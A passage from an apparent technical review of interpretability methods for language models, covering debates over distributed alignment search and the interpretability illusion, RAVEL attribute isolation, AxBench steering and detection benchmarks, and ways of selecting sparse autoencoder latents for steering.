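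Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". The toy network's output can be written as $x - x + x$, where the direction (1, 1, 0) adds $x$, (1, −1, 0) subtracts it, and the third neuron adds it again. In their view, the network contains several copies of $x$, and DAS correctly found one.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into an ordinary one. They consider the second description unlikely for GPT-2 small. It would require strong signals that almost exactly cancel, probably in many MLPs, and it does not explain why random weights give the same result.

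The two groups also interpret the MLP figures differently. Wu and colleagues treat changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, DAS changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP neurons, so accuracy alone was enough to identify the right location. They warn that the gap between logits can shrink by half without affecting any answer, for instance when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer. If one of them reliably removes half the gap, three such components together would change the answer.

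Makelov and colleagues found a similar illusion for facts in GPT-2 XL, such as directions that changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues object more strongly to this experiment because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction that simply makes the model answer "Rome" would pass. They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones, as RAVEL does.

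The remaining dispute is whether an intervention has to work through the model's normal route to count as an explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that inputs produce. The copied values come from a real input, but the whole vector may be one that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in the toy network.

The main RAVEL comparisons avoid the conditions most likely to produce the interpretability illusion. They apply DAS to the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and they count changed answers rather than small shifts in logits. But a city's last token is less of a bottleneck than the last token of a prompt, because attention may already have copied some of the city's attributes to other token positions. The scores also don't show which later components read the subspace.

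SAEs are probably less prone to the illusion. When the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, an SAE swap moves the vector only along decoder directions. SAE training fits these directions to the variation in natural activations, and activations vary very little along a dormant direction. DAS training can select any direction that produces the right answer, including a dormant one. Part of DAS's higher Cause score could therefore come from directions that a mask over SAE latents cannot use, but no experiment described here measures how much.

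### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation vector before swapping coordinates. An interchange intervention could instead use any one-to-one map, because the experimenter can invert the map after the swap to recover an ordinary vector. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test becomes uninformative without the restriction to linear maps, because under fairly weak assumptions any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task.

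Their assumptions include that different inputs produce different activation vectors and that later layers can produce every output from some activation vector. The role of these assumptions is easiest to see from what a sufficiently flexible map could do:

1. It recognises the input from its activation vector.
2. It calculates the values that the algorithm would compute for this input, such as a city's country and continent, and stores each in separate coordinates.
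3. After the swap, its inverse sends the new combination of values to an activation vector from which the later layers give the required answer.

The map then does the work that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. On the indirect object task, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised language models and also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, though neither group of models can do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map needed may partly reflect what a model has learned. But there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for higher accuracy, which is the dilemma the paper's title refers to.

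They also repeated the task from the original DAS paper, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects are alike. With DAS, the first layer had been easier to match to the proposed algorithms than the others. More flexible maps removed this difference and exceeded 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights. Higher scores from the BlackboxNLP entries that combined DAS with small neural networks could therefore come from the added networks, so these methods need a comparison with a randomly initialised model.

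A rotation preserves all distances and angles, and a DAS swap changes the base by a fixed linear function of the difference between source and base, so the rotation cannot treat each input as a special case. Sutter and colleagues note that their general result does not apply to linear maps.

Linearity alone is not enough, however. The misleading directions in GPT-2's MLP and in the MLP with random weights were both linear. A linear map can also memorise a small set of entities. Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities in a 768-dimensional stream. If the 40 vectors are linearly independent, as one would expect, then for any 40 values, even random ones, there is a direction that assigns those values to the cities. DAS still has to make the later layers give the right answers, which is harder, but linearity restricts it much less with 40 cities than with several thousand.

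Restricting DAS to linear subspaces can also make it miss attributes that are present. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly. DAS may therefore give a low score to an attribute that the model separates from the others but does not encode in a linear subspace.

### Swaps that produce unnatural vectors

The vector (3, 2, 1) in the toy network is outside the natural distribution, even though every copied value comes from a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates often produces such vectors.

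Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt2$ from the centre. A region contains the result of every such swap only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes do. DAS rotates the axes first, but the same result applies to the rotated coordinates.

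On RAVEL, a successful intervention may require an unnatural vector, because changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its other attributes creates a combination that no real city has.

The paper also measured the effect in language models using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points in one set have to travel to match those in another. Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and merely replacing vectors with their SAE reconstructions all produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than sets of natural vectors were from each other. Unnatural vectors are therefore a problem for SAEs as well as for supervised methods.

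Some of these changes are harmless. If later layers use only a coordinate's sign, a swap that makes the coordinate unusually large but leaves it positive does not affect the model's behaviour. A change that no later layer uses is also harmless for most claims about the output, but not for claims about what happens inside those layers.

Other changes activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant natural inputs. In the paper's example, three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between class A and class B to a class B vector leaves the first two units at zero but raises the third to 0.5. The network then outputs A, as the experimenter intended, but it does so through a unit that natural members of class A never activate.

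The altered vector can also cause errors that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, an additional input can make the network output C. With natural vectors, this does not happen when the input is below 1, but after the intervention it happens once the input exceeds 0.75. A test that used only inputs of 0.75 or less would miss this error.

### Keeping altered vectors closer to natural ones

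The proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, the experimenter finds natural inputs that already have the combination of values that the swap should produce, and averages their activation vectors. Write $\hat h$ for the altered vector and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ for this average. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}$$

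The first term penalises distance from the natural average, and the cosine term rewards pointing in the same direction. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new loss.

In a test of Boundless DAS on a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. *Addressing divergent representations* also tested a version of the loss that compares only the part of the vector inside each learned subspace. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this loss alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

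The original version is hard to apply to country and continent because no European city is in Japan, so there are no natural vectors to average for that combination. The version for separate subspaces avoids this problem because it could use Japanese cities for the country and European cities for the continent. However, the only evidence for it comes from artificial data. Neither version guarantees that an intervention avoids hidden pathways, because even a small change can activate one.

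### MDAS for language, one pair of cities at a time

An average score can also hide which entities a subspace works for. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for identifying those entities. One of their tests used an MDAS subspace for the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. They applied the subspace at the last token of the city's name, and chose layer 14 after trying several layers and subspace sizes from 32 to 2,048 directions. The training data had five times as many pairs testing language as pairs testing other attributes.

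On held-out prompts, the swap gave the expected answer in only 14.3% of cases. To see where it worked, Li and colleagues tested every pair of prompts in both directions. For example, they copied the language feature from the Paris prompt into the San Francisco prompt, and vice versa. They then drew a graph with one point for each prompt and an edge between two points if both swaps succeeded. Only about 10% of the possible edges were present.

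The next step was to look for groups of points with at least 98% of the possible edges. Finding the largest such group exactly would have taken too long, so the procedure started from the ten points with the most edges and added one point at a time. It found a group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, both with an accuracy of about 98%. Swaps among the remaining cities had very low accuracy.

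Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace is a "fragile abstraction". They argue that MDAS isolated language from the other attributes by collapsing languages into a few coarse groups, and as a result did not reliably transfer language between cities where it differs. Huang and colleagues' MDAS feature for language appears to show the same trade-off on unseen templates.

The groups may say even less for the subspace than this conclusion allows. When two cities share a language, the expected answer is the same before and after the swap. An empty feature would therefore succeed on every such pair. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and 15% were Spanish-speaking, pairs within these two groups would account for

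$$0.25^2 + 0.15^2 = 8.5\%$$

of all pairs, close to the observed 10%. These proportions are hypothetical, but they show that the graph could look much the same if the subspace transferred almost nothing. The edges between cities with different languages are the ones that would show whether the language moves, and there seem to be few of them.

Even so, one subspace is not enough to show that MDAS always fails on language. Huang and colleagues' feature for Llama2-7B changed the language for unseen cities in about half of cases. In *MIB*'s test of Llama-3.1-8B, DAS scored well above the 50% that an empty feature would get. The model, layer, prompts and training all affect how well the method works.

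Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on SAE latents at the same site, and it predicted a prompt's group with 90% accuracy. The groups are essentially languages, so this mainly shows that language can be read from the latents. The descriptions of the latents with the largest weights matched the languages only loosely.

Their method was more informative on an artificial logic task, where the variable of interest was

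$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

DAS found a direction for $o_5$ in a fine-tuned GPT-2 small with about 78% accuracy. Testing pairs showed that the direction worked mainly when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, in which case $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so it was tracking $o_3$ rather than the whole expression. A subspace can therefore get a fairly high DAS score even if it represents a different variable that usually has the same value as the target.

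### What the safeguards rule out

The usual safeguards address different failures, and several leave the illusion possible.

| Safeguard | What it helps detect | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| New entities and templates | Memorised training pairs | The illusory MLP direction, which worked on new names and templates |
| Networks with random weights | Methods flexible enough to fit any network | Hidden pathways that exist only in the trained model |
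| Small subspaces | Overfitting that needs many directions | Illusions along a single direction |
| Swapping the whole vector at the same site | Sites that do not transmit the attribute | Illusions at sites that do transmit it |
| Distance from natural activations | Unnatural vectors | Small changes that activate a hidden pathway |
| Results for each pair | Features that work only for some values | Subspaces that work for every pair by an unused route |

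Testing on new entities is the strongest of these safeguards on RAVEL. DAS has hundreds of thousands of trainable values, but they can't store the country of a city that is absent from its training data. If a swap from an unseen Japanese city makes the model answer "Japan", the information about that city must come from the model's own activations. The MDAS features for country and continent largely passed this test on Llama2-7B. The 40-city experiment in GPT-2 small did not include it.

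A small subspace also gives some protection against overfitting, but Huang and colleagues chose the final size by score alone, which usually favoured large subspaces. Reporting the score at each size would show how much of the performance depends on the extra directions.

A baseline with random weights would need a change to RAVEL's procedure, because RAVEL keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly and a randomly initialised model would get almost none right. Researchers could use the prompts that the trained model answers correctly and train DAS on the random model with the same labels. Any success on the training cities would show how much DAS can achieve without stored facts. On unseen cities, DAS should do little better than guessing from patterns in the names.

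A subspace can work on unseen cities even if the model doesn't normally use it. The disconnected part of an illusory direction also carries real information from the model, so the direction can work for new cities too. To rule this out, researchers would have to identify the components that read a city's country and check that the swap still works when it changes only what those components read. This check was possible on the names task because earlier work had already identified the attention heads involved.

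## AxBench: steering and detecting concepts

RAVEL and the names task check an intervention against one correct answer, such as a country or a name. In steering, an experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, so that a concept such as baseball appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with supervised methods on steering and on detecting which passages contain a concept.

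AxBench measures how well a direction steers and detects a concept, which is only part of isolating it. The supervised methods learn from texts labelled as containing the concept or not, and these labels, unlike counterfactual pairs, don't specify what should stay the same. A text can contain a concept to any degree, whereas a city is in exactly one country, so the experimenter has no source value to copy and must choose how strongly to steer. A steered response can run to 128 tokens and has no single correct wording, so a judge has to grade it.

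### Concepts, texts and models

The concepts come from the SAEs themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts automatically written descriptions of the latents in Gemma Scope. Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 of these descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models, which are further trained to follow requests.

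Each concept comes with 144 training examples, all written by a language model. According to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares several authors with AxBench, half are responses that contain the concept and the rest are responses to other instructions, without the concept. One of its example concepts is "terms related to apple trees".

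The basic SAE method needs no training examples, because it uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. Taking concepts from latent descriptions should favour SAEs, because every concept then has a latent that supposedly represents it, and the benchmark never tests concepts that the SAE failed to learn.

### A judge and a harmonic mean

For each concept, the steered model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of requests to AI assistants, at each of 14 steering strengths. A second language model gives every response three scores of 0, 1 or 2: $C$ for whether it contains the concept, $I$ for whether it follows the instruction, and $F$ for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, or zero if any of them is zero:

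$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Five of the ten instructions serve to choose the best strength for that method and concept, and the other five give the reported score.

Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction is to give tips on sleeping better. A fluent, helpful answer that mentions baseball in passing might get $C = 1$, $I = 2$ and $F = 2$, so its overall score is $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A fluent essay on baseball with no advice about sleep might get 2, 0 and 2, which gives an overall score of 0 even though the ordinary mean is 1.33.

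The harmonic mean avoids a weakness of the Disentangle score, which gives an empty feature about one half. An intervention that changes nothing leaves the instruction and fluency scores high, but the concept is normally absent, so the overall score is zero. An intervention that fills the text with the concept also gets zero if it ruins the answer.

Because the judge rates each criterion in whole numbers, a response's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAE averaged 0.165, so between 8% and 17% of its responses scored above zero. The rest scored zero on at least one of the three criteria.

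### Directions learned from labelled texts

Most of the methods produce one direction $w$ for each concept, and they differ in how they find it. To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of $w$ to each token's vector $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To detect the concept, the experimenter calculates how far each token's vector points along $w$ and averages the results over the passage.

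**Difference-in-means** subtracts the average vector of tokens in texts without the concept, $H^-$, from the average in texts with it, $H^+$:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

This needs no gradient descent. The supervised dictionary for the names task used nearly the same calculation, but with the mean over all prompts as the second term.

**The linear probe** learns to classify tokens. With $y_i = 1$ for tokens from texts that contain the concept and $y_i = 0$ for the others, it minimises the average binary cross-entropy over $n$ tokens:

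$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_i,\ \sigma(h_i \cdot w)\big)$$

**The supervised steering vector** (SSV) learns from the model's output. It adds $w$ to every token's vector and adjusts $w$ to make the responses that contain the concept as probable as possible:

$$\max_w \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\ h \leftarrow h + w\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$.

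**Rank-1 representation finetuning** (ReFT-r1), which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, trains one direction for both tasks. It first calculates a detection value for each token, $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$. The average of the $k$ largest values in the sequence then sets how strongly it steers during training:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_j\Big)\, w$$

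$$\min_w\ -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\ h \leftarrow h'\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} |a_i|$$

If the detection values are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0 and $k$ is 2, training adds $2w$ to every token, and the penalty applies to the remaining 0.5. The direction therefore has to produce the right text when added and give low detection values to most tokens. At test time, the experimenter sets the strength by hand, as with the other methods.

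The SAE method detects concepts with a latent's encoder direction and steers with its decoder direction. A second version, SAE-A, uses the 144 training texts to choose a latent. It takes each latent's highest activation on every text and picks the latent that best separates the texts with the concept from those without it.

AxBench also includes principal component analysis (PCA) on texts with the concept, and linear artificial tomography (LAT), which applies PCA to differences between activations. The prompting baseline puts a prompt about the concept, written by a language model, before the instruction. Three other baselines finetune the model on responses that contain the concept: full finetuning, LoReFT, and LoRA, which learns small changes to the weights.

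AxBench doesn't test DAS, but LoReFT is a close relative. With perpendicular directions of length 1 as the rows of $R$, its intervention at full strength is

$$h' = h + R^{\top}\big(Ah + b - Rh\big)$$

A DAS swap has the same form, but with the source vector's coordinates, $R\,h_{\mathrm{source}}$, in place of $Ah + b$. Steering has no source prompt to supply the values to write into the subspace, so LoReFT learns them.

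### Steering scores

The table gives the mean overall score at each site. The last column is the average percentage of concepts on which a method beat the SAE, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0 |
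| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8 |
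| Principal components | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3 |

Full finetuning covers only 20 concepts per site, on the smaller model. The paper's text gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means, but the values for the four sites average 81.8% and 58.7%.

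The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", holds for prompting, finetuning and difference-in-means, but not for the linear probe or the supervised steering vector, which steered worse than the SAE even though both train on labels. The lead of difference-in-means is modest and depends on the layer. At layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.158 against the SAE's 0.140 and won on 52.2% of concepts.

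ReFT-r1 has a much clearer lead, with more than three times the SAE's average score. Increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction score for every method, but ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruction score, so its advantage doesn't come from the choice of strength. LoReFT did better still, though it isn't limited to one direction at one layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues, who followed AxBench's set-up, ran LoReFT with four directions at each of four layers.

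The win rates also show how often the SAE fails. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the supervised steering vector averaged 0.001 over 2,500 test responses. Every response that passes scores at least 1, so at most three can have passed. Its win rate against the SAE was still 32.0%, which must come almost entirely from ties at zero. A tie counts as half a win, so the SAE must also have scored zero on about 63% of the concepts. The SAE's average of 0.151 at this layer comes from the remaining third or so, where the chosen latent had some effect.

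### Detection scores

For detection, each method ranks about 72 passages per concept. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
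| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
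| Principal components | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |

Difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 show no statistically significant differences in detecting concepts. The SAE does much worse, and the gap widens when the concept is rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. Wu, Arora and colleagues added 3,600 passages without the concept, so that only about 1% of passages contained it. Across the four sites, difference-in-means then had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.79, and the SAE had scores of 0.24 to 0.32.

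Much of the SAE's deficit in detection comes from how the latent is chosen. The same dictionaries reached 0.917 when the training labels were used to choose it. They usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but it was often not the one whose description named the concept.

High detection scores are weak evidence about the model's internals, however. The bag-of-words method scored 0.914 using only the word counts in a passage, not the model's activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in text written by language models. A direction could also score well by picking up those regularities.

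### Why a good detector can be a poor steering direction

SAE-A detected concepts far better than the basic SAE method (0.917 against 0.695) but steered slightly worse (0.157 against 0.165). The linear probe was among the best detectors but had the second-lowest steering score. The rank correlation between average detection and steering scores is only 0.29 across the eight methods that use a direction for both tasks.

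A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose a token's vector is $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is an unrelated quantity that varies from token to token. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels $n$ and leaves $c$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But adding this direction to a vector without the concept also changes the second coordinate, giving $(n + 1,\ n - 1)$ instead of the correct $(n + 1,\ n)$. Difference-in-means gives $(1, 0)$, the right direction to add, if $n$ has the same average in texts with and without the concept.

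*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which some vectors selected for steering may push the model away from the intended concept. It also notes that a principal component has no natural sign, so the experimenter has to work out which direction to steer in.

ReFT-r1 avoids part of this problem because its loss depends on the model's output. The same distinction mattered on RAVEL, where DAS, trained on the model's answers, scored higher than an adversarial probe trained on attribute labels. The supervised steering vector seems to contradict this pattern, since it also trains on the model's output but came last.

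### A better-trained steering vector

The steering vector's score of 0.026 is a poor measure of what such a vector can do. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained one steering vector per concept with the same kind of loss and obtained 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580 at the four sites. The average, 0.650, is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.543.

They searched more thoroughly for good training settings, with 72 runs for each combination of method and objective. They also varied the steering strength during training. Earlier methods varied it only at test time, so a vector could learn to work at one strength and fail at others.

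Their own method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), also changes the loss. For each instruction, it trains on one response that contains the concept and one that does not. The vector is trained to make the first response more probable when it is added, and the second more probable when any positive component along it is removed. RePS raised the average to 0.720.

Prompting remained ahead overall. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, with a different set of 100 concepts, it scored 1.547 and the RePS vector scored 1.269. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* also lists steering results, and the only entry above prompting is HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept. HyperSteer averages 0.917 and prompting 0.894, but HyperSteer has results for only two of the four sites. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead on the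 same sites is about 0.014.

### Labels, base models and noisy choices

Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to name particular words or tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. If a description is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the concept it names, because their training texts illustrate that concept, whereas the SAE method uses a latent that represents something else. Later work, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) and a study by Jørgensen and Hansen, obtained much higher SAE steering scores by selecting or labelling latents differently.

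No SAEs were available for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, so Wu, Arora and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the gap in steering, because the SAE's average was almost the same on Gemma-2-9B (0.166), which had no mismatch, as on Gemma-2-2B (0.164).

Choosing a steering strength based on five responses adds noise. When most responses score zero, one response that scores well by chance can decide which of the 14 strengths is used in the test. This probably hurts weak methods most, since a better method has several good strengths to choose from.

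The prompting result has little bearing on which method isolates an attribute better. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison can seem unfair because the models were trained to follow instructions. A prompt also doesn't identify any part of the activations, so even if prompting is the best way to produce a concept, it doesn't show where the model represents it.

### Side effects outside the score

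AxBench has no counterpart to the Isolation score, which checks that other attributes stay fixed. Its instruction-following and fluency scores detect general damage, but Shi and colleagues point out that this kind of procedure does not explicitly test off-target concepts. If the response was fluent and answered the question, a vector for Japan that also brought in tea, temples and the rest of Asia could get the same full marks as one that introduced Japan alone.

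*SteeringSafety* (2025) does measure changes outside the target, but for safety-related behaviours rather than concepts. Its entanglement score is based on the squared change in each behaviour that the experimenter did not intend to steer. Across three models, five methods and three steering targets, only 132 of 990 measurements of these behaviours showed no change. Of the rest, 515 showed harmful changes and 343 showed beneficial ones. The harmful changes were also larger, so they made up 84.3% of the total entanglement.

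*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the AxBench approach to 15 metrics, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and evaluated 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. No method that edits activations made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall.

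Among the methods that edit activations, those that train an intervention directly tended to have a better balance than those that do not, such as SAE latents and difference-in-means. This agrees with ReFT-r1's advantage on AxBench and extends it to a wider range of side effects. But none of the 15 metrics tests whether steering towards one concept also introduces closely related ones, the kind of error RAVEL detects when changing the country also changes the language.

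## Whether better selection of sparse autoencoder features closes the gap

Defenders of SAEs often reply to AxBench that the dictionaries contained good latents but the benchmark used the wrong ones. AxBench's results support this for detection but not for steering, which did not improve when Wu, Arora and colleagues used labelled texts to choose latents. The results left open whether the dictionaries contained better latents for steering.

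There was some reason to expect that better feature selection would close the gap. On the names task in GPT-2 small, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* had reported that choosing the SAE with a low-compute heuristic made edits much better.

### Input scores and output scores

A latent can detect a concept without making the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov measure these two roles separately. Both measures use the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier point in the model and converts it into a score for every token, using the model's own final step. Applied to a latent's decoder direction, the logit lens lists the tokens that the direction would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 tokens, $L$.

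For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent is strongly active and record the most strongly activating token in each. With $T$ for the set of these tokens,

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", as far as the SAE's layer.
2. Find the largest activation of any latent, add ten times this value to the chosen latent, and let the remaining layers run.
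3. Among the 20 tokens in $L$, find the one that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, calculate $(1 - r/V)\,p$.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the run without the intervention, which is usually close to zero.

The weight $1 - r/V$ is almost 1 for any token ranked near the top, because the vocabulary is so large. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the model's next token is the highest-ranked token from the list. Computing the score requires no labelled data and takes about six seconds per latent.

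Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 latents at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

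Arad and colleagues first steered with each latent and counted how many tokens from $L$ appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random instead of by score made no significant difference. But the output score is based on the same 20 tokens in $L$ as the count, so part of the gain comes from that overlap.

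### The gain from filtering on AxBench

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text contains the described concept. Arad and colleagues used its 500 concepts for each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The last four rows below are scores that Wu, Arora and colleagues had reported earlier.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
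| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench: SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| AxBench: ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| AxBench: LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| AxBench: prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over AxBench's SAE scores. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter gives a 1.9-fold gain at layer 20 and a 1.2-fold gain at layer 31. At layer 31, the score rises from AxBench's 0.140 to 0.470 with the strictest filter, but three quarters of that rise came before any filtering.

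Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher. They also used a different judge model. Another likely cause is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores for each response, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues first average each of the three scores over a concept's five test responses, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept, scoring 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both responses zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither response both expresses the concept and follows the instruction. Averaging first never gives a lower result, so it favors the SAE rows over the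 AxBench rows.

Each AxBench concept comes with one latent, and if that latent fails the threshold, the filter drops the concept from the average instead of finding a better latent. The supervised averages still cover all 500 concepts. The filter therefore identifies latents that are usable for steering, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs one particular concept.

With these advantages, the filtered SAE scores higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report that it reaches 90.7% of the score of the best method that works on the model's representations, but they use LoRA's score for this comparison. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the SAE reaches only 86.7% of ReFT-r1's score. Steering vectors later trained by Wu, Yu and colleagues scored 0.788 and 0.580 at the same two layers, so the filtered SAE does not match the best supervised directions at either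 layer.

### Matching latents to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the written descriptions altogether, by matching latents to Stack Exchange tags with a rescaled F1 score. Write $\tau$ for the share of a post's tokens above which an active latent predicts the tag, $\pi$ for the share of posts with the tag, and $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The score is

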